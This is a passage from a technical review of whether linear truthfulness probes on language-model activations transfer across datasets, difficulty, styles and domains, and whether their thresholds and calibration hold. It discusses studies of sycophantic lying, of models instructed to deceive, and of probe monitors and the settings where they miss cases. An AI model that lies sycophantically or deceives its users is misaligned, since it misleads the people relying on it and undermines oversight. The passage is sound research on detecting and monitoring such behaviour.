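Few experiments vary difficulty as cleanly as the step series that Poulis and colleagues built. More often, researchers collect several datasets, train a probe on each one and test it on all of them. Seven datasets give a seven-by-seven table of AUROCs. The diagonal shows how well each probe does on new examples from its own dataset, and these scores are the ceilings for calculating transfer gaps. Researchers usually also compare the probes' weight vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

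When a probe fails to transfer between datasets, it is hard to attribute the failure to difficulty. Moving from trivia to mathematical word problems also changes the topic, the format, the length of the answers and the number of steps, and any of these could be responsible. Successful transfer is more informative, because a probe that still works after all these changes also works despite whatever change in difficulty came with them.

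### Seven question-answering datasets

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer questions from seven datasets and used another language model to grade the answers. They fitted logistic regressions to the activation at the token that ends each answer, so their probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct. Four of the datasets cover general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA and SQuAD). BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP contains simple arithmetic word problems, and GSM8K contains more complex ones.

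Probes trained on any one of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on the other two. Transfer to and from biology and mathematics was poor. Azizian and colleagues got similar results with two other models, and at both the last layer and a layer three-quarters of the way through the network.

The transfer involving SimpleQA is the most relevant to difficulty. OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, whereas TriviaQA consists of ordinary quiz questions. Both require the model to recall a fact, so the result fits Mallen and colleagues' finding, from obscure books and small towns, that a probe can still work on rarer facts when the kind of task stays the same.

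A probe for the model's own correctness can do well without detecting truth. Suppose it learns to recognise questions about obscure people, which the model usually gets wrong. It will then predict errors well on any trivia dataset but be useless for arithmetic, where errors come from long calculations. Campos and colleagues saw something similar when they predicted whether programs were correct. Poor transfer between trivia and mathematics may therefore mean only that the two kinds of question are hard for different reasons.

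### Reading small cosines

Most pairs of probe directions in this experiment had a cosine similarity below 0.5. TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transfer well to each other, had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Across all pairs, cosine similarity correlated with how well a probe transferred (r = 0.59). Azizian and colleagues call the directions largely orthogonal and argue that this causes the failures to transfer.

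"Orthogonal" is too strong for these cosines. The activations have 3,584 entries, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√3,584, or about 0.017. A cosine of 0.2 would be twelve standard deviations from zero. The correlation of 0.59 means that cosines account for about a third of the variation in transfer. Its p-value of 0.00004 is valid only if the 42 combinations of training and test set are independent, but there are only 21 different cosines, and every dataset appears in 12 of the combinations.

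Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Correctness Is a Direction*, using differences in means. These estimate loadings, so comparing them is closer to a metric test than comparing weights. They gave models a question with each candidate answer in turn and averaged the difference between correct and incorrect answers over fifty questions. They compared the directions for school science (the ARC-Challenge dataset), high-school biology (part of MMLU) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). In two of three small models, every cosine had an absolute value below 0.15. Yet on related MMLU subjects, choosing answers with the ARC direction was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than using the models' own probabilities, while on TruthfulQA it failed. If transfer can either succeed or fail when directions are nearly perpendicular, the angle between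 them is unlikely to fully explain whether it works.

Sampling error also makes cosines smaller, especially with only fifty questions. A useful baseline would be the cosine between two directions fitted to separate halves of the same dataset.

Azizian and colleagues also fitted sparse probes, using a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Most pairs of sparse probes had less than 15% overlap in the entries they used. But many entries of an activation vector carry similar information, and the penalty tends to keep one of several near-duplicates more or less arbitrarily. Two sparse probes can therefore detect the same property through different entries.

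Studies of individual neurons have found mixed evidence of transfer. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), classifiers based on selected neurons had an average AUROC of 0.783 in their original domain and 0.563 in five others. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), the neurons selected for BioASQ and Natural Questions did not overlap in Gemma 3 4B, but classifiers built on them still performed better than chance when transferred in either direction.

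Azizian and colleagues suggest that probes fail because activations from different tasks form separate clusters. In the measurement model, the distance between clusters is a difference in τ, which shifts all the scores from one task equally and leaves their order unchanged. Separate clusters are therefore a good reason to expect a scalar failure, but they do not by themselves explain a low AUROC.

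### Training on many datasets at once

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, suspected that a probe trained on one dataset mostly learns that dataset's peculiarities. A logistic regression trained on TruthfulQA correctly classified 82% of new TruthfulQA examples but only 54% of examples from eight other datasets. Part of that drop could come from a shifted intercept, because the cut-off was fixed at zero. The researchers then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other kinds. Accuracy rose to about 70% with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, and a difference-in-means probe reached 77% with Mistral-7B. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each, since ten per dataset worked about as well as 800.

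Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that their probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, but not between tasks that need different ones. They concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness. A method that used only the model's output probabilities could match much of the transfer they did see. They also replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so a probe that ranked answers backwards would have looked successful.

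Azizian and colleagues tested whether more varied training data would help their probes transfer. They trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, and in every case the probe did much worse than one trained on the seventh. A more flexible classifier, made of 16 small neural networks and a component that chooses between them, did no better than a linear probe, even when they tuned its settings on the target dataset.

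When Azizian and colleagues added the target dataset to the training data, however, a single linear probe performed nearly as well as the seven specialised ones. So did the sum of the seven separate weight vectors. They take the sum's performance as evidence that the vectors are perpendicular, reasoning that overlapping vectors would interfere with each other. But if all seven vectors were identical, their sum would be that vector multiplied by seven and would work just as well.

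A more telling test restricted the target probe to weighted sums of the six other probes, using labelled target data to choose the six weights. The best sum did worse than an unrestricted probe, so the best direction for the target has a component that no weighted sum of the other six can provide. This can happen even when truth is represented in the same way across datasets, as the earlier example with changing noise showed.

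### Five types of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues mostly used statements that they supplied to the model. They wanted to know whether one direction covers five types of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical. For the first four types, they made each false statement by altering a true one, so the true and false statements concern the same facts and a probe cannot separate them by detecting how hard the question is.

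In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a probe trained on any one type of statement had an AUROC above 0.95 on that type and transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. These results are close to a best case, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the kind of probe that transferred best among these same types.

They also tested two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in science, technology and mathematics, then asked each question again with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. The comparison case used the same question and biography, but the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model ends up agreeing with the expert in both cases, so a probe could not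 distinguish them by detecting agreement.

A probe trained on such examples recognised new ones with an AUROC above 0.95, but probes trained on the five truth types reached only about 0.55. The difference between lying and being wrong doesn't explain this failure. Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so every lie was also a false answer, but the probes still failed.

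The second kind of lying is less of a problem. Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then gave it true and false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies, because those violate the instruction. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary truth types. Because the labels were reversed, a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have scored 0. The result therefore suggests that the probe responded to literal truth, though imperfectly. Someone who wants to know whether a statement is true would not count this as a failure of transfer.

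Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, including both kinds of lying. This probe did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

### How transfer can fail when a shared direction exists

Ying and colleagues conclude from this last result that failed transfer is not evidence against a shared truth direction. A probe uses whatever best separates its training examples. If a domain has its own strong cue, a probe trained on it will rely mostly on that cue, even if a weaker one would have worked in every domain.

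Suppose, as an invented example, that activations have three entries, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The average activations of true and false statements differ by (1, 4, 0) in domain A and by (1, 0, 4) in domain B. The first entry is a shared truth direction, and a probe that used it alone would have an AUROC of 0.76 in both domains. A difference-in-means probe trained on A has weights (1, 4, 0). Its AUROC is above 0.99 on A but only 0.57 on B, because it gives the second entry four times the weight of the first, and in B the second entry is only noise.

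The same example also shows why the joint probe is weaker evidence of a shared direction than it seems. A difference-in-means probe trained on equal numbers of examples from both domains has weights proportional to (1, 2, 2) and an AUROC of 0.98 on each domain. If we remove the shared entry, so that the differences are (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), the weights become proportional to (0, 2, 2) and the AUROC is still 0.98 on each domain.

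| Activations | Trained on A, tested on A | Trained on A, tested on B | Trained on both, tested on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a shared truth direction | above 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Without one | above 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

In either case, we would expect poor transfer between pairs of domains and a successful joint probe. A joint probe may add together several unrelated directions. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss why their general direction has little useful effect on the model's answers.

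When we test a joint probe on a domain it wasn't trained on, AUROC stays at 0.50 without a shared entry, however many domains we train on. With a shared entry, AUROC rises as we add training domains, because the shared entry contributes in every domain while averaging dilutes each domain's own cue. If every domain follows the same pattern as A and B, AUROC on a new domain is 0.57 after training on one domain, 0.64 after six and 0.72 after forty.

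Liu and colleagues' results fit the second case, because accuracy on new kinds of task generally rose as they added training tasks. Their best results were well short of perfect. Azizian and colleagues' six training datasets may have been too few to reveal a weak shared direction. Neither experiment rules out that the tasks share something other than truth, such as how plausible an answer sounds.

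### A cosine that takes the data into account

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues replaced the ordinary cosine with the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √[(w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B)]

Here w_A is the probe being transferred, w_B is a reference probe trained on the target dataset, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations. If Σ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the ordinary cosine.

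The choice between the ordinary and Mahalanobis cosine matters because activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. Ying and colleagues put the effective number of dimensions in their data below 100, although each vector has 8,192 entries. In a simplified example with three uncorrelated entries, the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the other two have standard deviations of 0.01. The weight vectors (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have an ordinary cosine of 0.04, so they look almost perpendicular. But they give nearly the same score to every statement, and their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.998.

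Across all pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted the AUROC of a transferred probe with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Ordinary cosines were near zero for most pairs, even between definitional and empirical statements, where AUROC was 0.99. Low cosines like those Azizian and colleagues found are therefore poor evidence that tasks have separate truth directions.

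The Mahalanobis cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data, because the scores w_A·x and w_B·x have covariance w_AᵀΣw_B and variances w_AᵀΣw_A and w_BᵀΣw_B. If the reference probe separates true from false almost perfectly, its scores nearly match the labels, so the other probe's correlation with those scores is close to its correlation with the labels. AUROC also measures how well a probe's scores agree with the labels, so the two measures have to be related, which makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising.

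We can work out the relationship using the loading k and standard deviation σ defined earlier. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the correlation between a probe's scores and the labels is

r = (k/σ) / √(4 + (k/σ)²)

while AUROC is Φ(k/(σ√2)), as before. Both depend only on k/σ, and over most of their range they trace out nearly a straight line, AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.564r.

| k/σ | Correlation with the labels | AUROC | Straight line |
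|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) proved the general result for reference probes that separate the classes less perfectly. They also confirmed that the relationship is not specific to truth. It held with an R² above 0.93 in three models and for probes that classified gender or performed other standard language tasks. The ordinary cosine fit much worse, with an R² as low as 0.06. The R² for the Mahalanobis cosine fell to 0.79 when they used difference-in-means probes as references, because these can be far from the best separator.

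Computing the Mahalanobis cosine requires a reference probe, which ordinarily requires labelled target data. Anyone who has such data can measure the transferred probe's AUROC directly. Questions nobody can answer have no labels, so we can't use the cosine to predict whether a probe will work on them. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest using an unsupervised probe as the reference. This would remove the need for labels only if the unsupervised probe had found truth on the hard questions, which is what we are trying to find out.

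Like AUROC, the Mahalanobis cosine cannot detect a shifted intercept, or a change in k when σ changes in proportion.

### Erasing and steering

Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different generality by training a probe on all domains, subtracting from each activation its component along the probe's direction, and training another probe on what was left. They repeated this to obtain several perpendicular directions that each worked across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test in which the model lies about insider trading.

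After the general directions were removed, most probes trained on a single domain still worked in that domain but did little better than chance elsewhere. This helps interpret the good transfer among the five truth types, since a probe trained on definitional statements can transfer well to empirical ones even though each type also has directions of its own.

In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues erased all the information a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth, then retrained probes on the other types. The new probes still worked almost perfectly on the type they were trained on. On the remaining types, some transferred well and others failed completely, depending on which type had been erased. Ying and colleagues favor the explanation that most directions are each shared by three to six domains, including the lying tests.

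These results concern what a probe can detect. To find out what the model uses, they pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along various directions while it chose between a correct answer and a wrong one of the same kind, on 1,024 factual questions. On average, pushing along a domain-specific direction multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 1.05, and pushing along the general direction multiplied them by about 0.93. Both effects are small, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours directions learned from factual statements, because every test question is about a fact. The comparison gives some support to the idea that the general direction is a sum of other directions and that the model does not use this sum itself.

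Sycophantic lies were easier to detect before the models had been trained as assistants. Probes trained on truth types other than ethics reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies with the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 with the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern only when Ying and colleagues penalized large probe weights more heavily. If further training can weaken transfer between two domains, a probe that passed a test on one version of a model needs to be tested again on the next.

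### From plain statements to exam questions

Bao and colleagues ran a test closer to the intended use of a truthfulness probe. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for simple statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventors, then tested the probes on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and on the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions. On both, the probes ranked correct answers above incorrect ones better than chance. Ranking generally improved when the prompt contained solved examples. On MMLU, getting three of the five examples wrong made almost no difference.

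For most people, answering professional exam questions is harder than identifying an animal's class. The format and subject also change in this experiment, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, but it shows that probes can transfer despite all three changes.

When Bao and colleagues trained probes on MMLU itself, AUROC was generally lower than for probes trained on simple statements. This made the transfer gap negative, probably because the MMLU probe overfitted. It had 4,096 weights but only 3,990 training examples, which were 70% of a set with 50 questions per subject and two answers per question. Its AUROC is therefore only a lower bound on how well a linear probe could detect truth on MMLU.

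Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the model's TriviaQA answers, 55.3% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the incorrect ones. If the scores have normal distributions with equal spread, the separation k/σ is about 1.1 and the intercept is about 0.9 standard deviations above the cut-off. A probe that was well centred on simple statements would then have accepted far too many trivia answers. The cause may be the change from supplied statements to generated answers, as in Azaria and Mitchell's experiment, where the shift was in the same direction.

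They also tested for configural invariance by training probes on affirmative statements and evaluating them on the negations. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, a lenient criterion that still distinguishes probes that rank statements in the right order from those that rank them backwards. The probes succeeded on none of six topics with Llama-2-7B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

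### What the two main studies imply about loadings

Azizian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Ying and colleagues, but one comparable test gave similar results in both studies. A single linear probe trained on all the datasets did about as well, or nearly as well, as the specialised probes. The more pessimistic results come from probes trained on mixtures that left out the target dataset. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain they tested it on, so its success does not contradict those results.

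The studies' probes also predicted different things. Azizian and colleagues predicted whether the model would answer correctly, which depends heavily on how hard the question is for the model. Most of Ying and colleagues' probes judged whether supplied statements were true, using true and false versions of the same claim. The first design allows a probe to learn a task-specific sign of difficulty, which the second largely prevents. This could explain much of the disagreement, though nobody seems to have tested this by running both designs on the same questions.

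On metric invariance, Azizian and colleagues' results imply that the separation k/σ falls sharply from recall to mathematics when the target is the model's own correctness, but they don't establish that the loading of truth itself changes. Their probes transferred well among the three recall datasets, which is consistent with equal loadings but doesn't demonstrate them.

Ying and colleagues report the clearest large drop in probe performance. Their transferred probes reached an AUROC of 0.55 on sycophantic lies, against a ceiling of more than 0.95. These values correspond to separations of 0.18 and at least 2.33 standard deviations, so the probes kept less than 8% of the available separation, compared with about 19% when Poulis and colleagues moved a probe from F3 to F4. Difficulty may have contributed, because the sycophancy questions come from science exams and the model was more likely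 to give in to the expert's opinion when it was less confident. Testing the same probes on the same questions without that opinion would show how much difficulty contributed.

Among the five truth types, AUROC is too close to 1 to measure loadings precisely. A small fall in AUROC, from 0.999 to 0.99, corresponds to a drop of about a quarter in separation, from 4.4 to 3.3 standard deviations. Poulis and colleagues also point out that the five types differ far more in subject matter than in difficulty. Most of the statements are basic facts that people can check at once, so even perfect transfer among them would only be transfer between easy questions.

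## Whether a threshold set on easy questions still holds

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks statements, which is sometimes all people need. Someone choosing between two answers to the same question can take the one with the higher score. But a system that handles one answer at a time, for instance to decide whether to show it to a user, needs a threshold, and people can set a threshold only by using statements they already know to be true or false. Reviewing the fifty lowest-scoring answers in a mixed batch also requires scores that are comparable between easy and hard questions. Otherwise, false answers to hard questions may score higher than true answers to easy ones and never reach a reviewer.

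If showing a false statement does nine times as much harm as withholding a true one, a statement is worth showing only when it is more than 90% likely to be true. In the earlier example, where the easy group has a = 0, k = 2 and σ = 1, the log-odds of truth are 2s, so the cut-off score is ln(9)/2 = 1.10, and 2% of false statements pass it. If the intercept is one unit higher on hard questions, 14% of false hard statements pass, and a hard statement exactly at the cut-off has only a 55% chance of being true. The probe still ranks statements within the hard group as well as before. It could therefore pass the configural and metric tests and still let through false statements at seven times the rate on hard questions as on easy ones, so scalar invariance is the most important test in practice.

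Strict cut-offs are the most sensitive to such shifts. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift that raises them by half a standard deviation more than triples a false-alarm rate of 1%, to 3.4%, but only about doubles a rate of 16%, to 31%. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes for conversations that could lead to serious harm, not for truth. Their best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. On their test datasets, with a cut-off that flagged 1% of the other conversations, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones.

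### Medical exam questions in four styles

Mishra and colleagues give the most detailed figures for a truthfulness probe, although they varied the wording and source of questions but not their difficulty. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a dataset modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's own words, a clinician's abbreviated notes and casual internet writing. In the notes, for example, right-sided heart failure becomes "R-sided HF".

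For each of four models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, they trained logistic-regression probes on the textbook versions of 400 facts and tested them on all four versions of the other 100. The average AUROC on new textbook answers was 0.775. In separate experiments, they changed the medical specialty or the exam instead of the style.

| Change from training to testing | Fall in average AUROC |
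|---|---|
| From textbook prose to the other three styles | 0.095 |
| From seven medical specialties to eight others | 0.031 |
| From MedQA to the medical questions in MMLU | 0.12 |
| From MedQA to MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that a change of style does less damage than a change of exam, but this conclusion depends on how they chose the layer. For each style, they used the layer that best ranked answers in that style, which requires labelled answers in that style. For the other exams, they kept the layer that had done best on textbook answers. When they used that layer for the styles too, the fall was 0.160, larger than for MMLU.

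The MedMCQA result may also depend less on the exam than it seems to. The original questions gave an AUROC of 0.561, and rewriting 100 of them as MedQA-style case descriptions without changing the answers gave 0.559. Mishra and colleagues therefore rule out question format and suspect how the exam's wrong options were written. But when Claude rewrote the answers too, AUROC rose to 0.727, even though the wrong options still made the same claims.

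Answer length could explain part of that rise. Claude tends to write correct answers somewhat longer than wrong ones, so a classifier that only counts words reaches an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten styles, compared with 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers. Mishra and colleagues argue that this cannot affect their comparisons because they built all the inputs the same way, but the original MedMCQA answers are an exception. The probes also detect something besides length, since a probe trained and tested on MedQA's original options still had an AUROC of 0.653. There is no comparable result for a probe trained and tested on MedMCQA's original answers, so we can't calculate a transfer gap.

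The comparison closest to hard versus easy questions is rare versus common diseases. In all 16 combinations of model and style, AUROC was at least as high for rare diseases as for common ones. With Qwen2.5-7B and the patient style, it was 0.88 for rare diseases and 0.75 for common ones. This agrees with the evidence from obscure books and small towns that rarity alone does not necessarily make a probe fail. Mishra and colleagues suggest that rare diseases have distinctive vocabulary, which may make right and wrong answers easier to separate.

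However, the keyword search that sorted the facts found only 38 about rare diseases. Just four of these were in the textbook test set, and the figures for the other styles appear to include facts whose textbook versions the probe had trained on. The training set also mixed rare and common diseases. So the result doesn't show whether a probe trained only on common diseases would work on rare ones, or whether the same cut-off would suit both.

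### How far the cut-off moved

Mishra and colleagues also looked for the best threshold in each style, the one that maximises the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. For Llama-3-8B, the best threshold was a probability of 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' words, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual writing. They conclude that a threshold tuned on one style doesn't transfer to another.

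That range makes the problem look bigger than it is. The probes give most answers a probability near 0 or near 1, so even a large change in the cut-off between these extremes changes few verdicts. For Llama-3-8B and the patient style, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.97 changes the verdict on 24 of the 200 answers. For casual writing, moving it from 0.5 to 0.04 changes 20. Because so few answers lie in between, a handful can determine the best cut-off. Across all 16 combinations, using the best cut-off instead of 0.5 raised accuracy by 0.04 on average and by 0.09 at most. Even these gains are optimistic, because the researchers chose each cut-off on the same answers they used to measure its accuracy.

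Keeping the cut-off at 0.5 and counting what passes it gives a better measure of the shift. The paper reports accuracy A at that cut-off, together with F1, a measure that combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers accepted. Each test set has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, so the two figures determine how many of each the probe accepted:

share of correct answers accepted = F1 × (1 − A)/(1 − F1)
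share of wrong answers accepted = share of correct answers accepted − (2A − 1)

The table gives the results, with correct answers accepted first and wrong answers accepted second.

| Model | Textbook | Patient | Clinical notes | Casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60% / 32% | 83% / 61% | 38% / 19% | 20% / 9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66% / 27% | 76% / 40% | 11% / 4% | 33% / 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% / 21% | 60% / 33% | 83% / 75% | 48% / 15% |
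| Llama-3-8B | 74% / 26% | 51% / 22% | 84% / 65% | 45% / 19% |

These shifts are too large to be sampling error. With Llama-3-8B, the share of wrong answers accepted rises from 26% on textbook prose to 65% on clinical notes, each with a standard error of about 5 points. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the intercept is at the cut-off for textbook prose, 0.7 standard deviations above it for clinical notes and 0.5 below it for casual writing.

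The direction of the shift depends on the model. On clinical notes, the probes for Qwen and Llama accept most wrong answers, while the probes for the two Gemma models reject most correct ones, so one correction for clinical notes would not suit every model. Some of the variation may come from the choice of layer, since the probes for different styles may use different layers. A user with one fixed probe might see smaller or larger shifts.

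The table also shows that the best cut-off is a poor guide to the intercept. For the patient style, Llama's probe accepts fewer answers of both kinds than it does on textbook prose, so the scores have moved down relative to the fixed cut-off, even though the best cut-off of 0.97 suggests that they have moved up.

### Calibration error and Platt scaling

A cut-off of 90% only makes sense if the probe is well calibrated. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into ten bins, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and compute

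ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |share true in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

where n_b is the number of statements in bin b and n is the total. If a probe gives every statement a probability of 0.9 and 60% are true, the ECE is 0.3.

Mishra and colleagues found an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.341. The ECE was already 0.231 on new textbook answers, so the change of style doesn't explain much of this error. Overfitting is a probable cause. The probes had 2,304 to 4,096 weights but only 800 training examples, so they could separate those examples almost perfectly and then give overly extreme probabilities on new answers.

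Platt scaling is a standard correction. It leaves the probe alone and fits a second, much smaller logistic regression to its scores:

p = σ(αs + β)

where σ is the logistic function. A smaller α makes extreme probabilities more moderate, and β moves the point at which the probability is one half. This is the right form of correction for the bell-curve model used earlier. In that model the log-odds of truth are k(s − a)/σ², with σ now the standard deviation of the scores, so the ideal values are α = k/σ² and β = −ka/σ². A change in the intercept alters β, and a change in the loading alters both.

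After Platt scaling, the average ECE fell to 0.135. Mishra and colleagues fitted the scaling separately for each model and style, so the correction for clinical notes came from labelled clinical notes. The lower ECE shows that labels from a new style can improve calibration on that style, but it doesn't show whether a correction fitted to textbook prose would help elsewhere.

The remaining 0.135 is also hard to interpret, because a small sample produces calibration error by chance. Each measurement used about 100 answers per model and style. If 100 predictions are spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe has an expected ECE of about 0.10, since the share of true statements among ten will rarely match the prediction. The expected ECE is lower if the predictions fall into fewer bins. It is therefore unsurprising that only one of the 16 combinations got below the conventional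 limit of 0.05. The raw figure of 0.341 is much too large to be due to chance.

### A cut-off moved from one set of rules to another

The clearest test of a transferred cut-off comes from probes for compliance with rules, not truth. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used case descriptions from 20 areas, including European data-protection law, US health privacy and online platform policies. They fitted a difference-in-means probe to Llama-3.2-1B's activations in each area, then applied each probe and its cut-off to the other 19.

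| Measure | Same area | Another area |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| False alarms, with a cut-off set to give 5% | 5% | 7% for the median pair, 26–31% at the 95th percentile |
| ECE after Platt scaling | 0.023 | 0.156 |

The probes ranked cases almost as well in a new area as in their own, with an AUROC of at least 0.79 for all 380 pairs. The cut-off usually worked tolerably well too, but in about one pair in twenty, the probe wrongly flagged at least 25% of compliant cases, compared with an intended 5%. If the scores of compliant cases follow bell curves with equal spread, a rise from 5% to 26% means the scores shifted by one standard deviation. Small samples are unlikely to explain all of this, because Sadhu and colleagues also examined a subset of 210 pairs chosen to limit their effect.

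Their Platt scaling result addresses a question the medical experiment left open. A correction that worked well in one area left an average error of 0.156 in another. The correction includes an intercept fitted to the first area, so it transfers no better than a cut-off.

These areas may be more alike than easy and hard questions are. All the cases follow the same template, and deleting the rule from the text raised AUROC slightly, to 0.955. The probe evidently responds to signs that something improper happened, which look similar in every area. In a separate experiment, Sadhu and colleagues trained a probe on ten different datasets about regulation, professional questions and harmful content, and tested it on an eleventh. The average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for probes fitted to the dataset being tested. So a larger change in the data can harm the ranking as well as the cut-off.

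### Repairs that need labels

Correcting an intercept takes only a few labelled hard questions. With n true and n false hard statements, the standard error of the estimated intercept is σ/√(2n), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Ten of each give a standard error of 0.22σ, which is small enough to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

Sadhu and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to detect unsafe content, on the compliance cases. It ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but at its standard threshold it missed most violations and its F1 was only 0.16. Choosing a new threshold on ten labelled pairs raised F1 to 0.77, close to the 0.80 reached with all the available labelled data.

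Platt scaling needs the same kind of labels, but somewhat more of them, because it estimates a slope as well as a shift. Neither repair improves the ranking within the hard group. That requires retraining the probe. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on a mixture of all four styles, which raised AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by an average of 0.061 and lowered it on textbook prose by at most 0.033. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where they wanted to use a probe improved its ranking there.

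All these repairs assume that somebody can label the hard questions. Where nobody can, only repairs that use unlabelled examples are available.

### Rescaling without labels

The simplest such repair is to standardise the activations, subtracting the mean of each entry in the activation vector and dividing by its standard deviation. Computing these means and standard deviations on the hard questions instead of the easy ones requires no labels and might cancel a shift caused by difficulty.

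In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared these two choices for probes that detect lies. They trained small neural networks on replies in which a model was either truthful or followed an instruction to deceive, then tested the networks on other kinds of lies, such as denying knowledge of the answer to a dangerous question. With the most data and full access to the model's layers, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on the new kinds.

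Rescaling with the new data's statistics made little difference on average. AUROC changed by no more than 0.014 for one kind of lie and by up to 0.03 or 0.04 on average for the others, with changes of up to 0.11 for a single model. Goyal and colleagues don't report whether these changes were improvements. Even if they all were, a gain of 0.04 would recover only about an eighth of the 0.32 lost in transfer.

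AUROC is also the wrong measure for judging this repair. With a linear probe, changing the means only moves the intercept, which doesn't affect AUROC, so only the new standard deviations can change the score. Both changes can affect the neural networks in this experiment, but a corrected intercept would show most clearly at a fixed cut-off. The researchers report no results for one, so how much rescaling helps there is unknown.

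There is a more basic reason to expect trouble. If a share q of the statements is true, their average score is

a + k(q − ½)

If the average probe score changes between easy and hard questions, the cause may be a different intercept, a different share of true statements, or both. Without labels, we can't tell which from the average alone.

Suppose the probe works the same way on easy and hard questions. True statements score 1 on average and false ones −1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 0. Half the easy statements are true, so their average score is 0. Only 10% of the hard statements are true, so their average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. Re-centring adds 0.8 to every hard score to bring the average back to 0.

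| 1,000 hard statements, 100 of them true | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Share of accepted statements that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 84 | 143 | 37% |
| Re-centred scores | 96 | 379 | 20% |

The repair has introduced an intercept error, and the probe now labels 42% of false statements as true instead of 16%. This could easily happen in practice, because a model is likely to get hard questions wrong more often than easy ones.

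Differences this large occur in real datasets. For Llama-3.3-70B, 56% of the training replies used by Goyal and colleagues were lies, compared with 6.5% of the replies about dangerous knowledge. If a linear probe separated lies from honest replies equally well in both sets, with a cut-off halfway between the average lie and the average honest reply, re-centring would move the average honest reply about dangerous knowledge almost exactly to the cut-off. The probe would then flag about half of those 2,000 honest replies as lies.

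Using the median score has the same weakness. McKenzie and colleagues use a probe as a first filter and send the conversations that score closest to the median to a larger, more expensive model. They chose the median over a probability of 0.5 because the probe was imperfectly calibrated. This worked on their test sets, which they had balanced so that half the conversations were high-stakes. If only 5% were high-stakes, the median would fall among the ordinary conversations, and many of the doubtful cases would score well above it.

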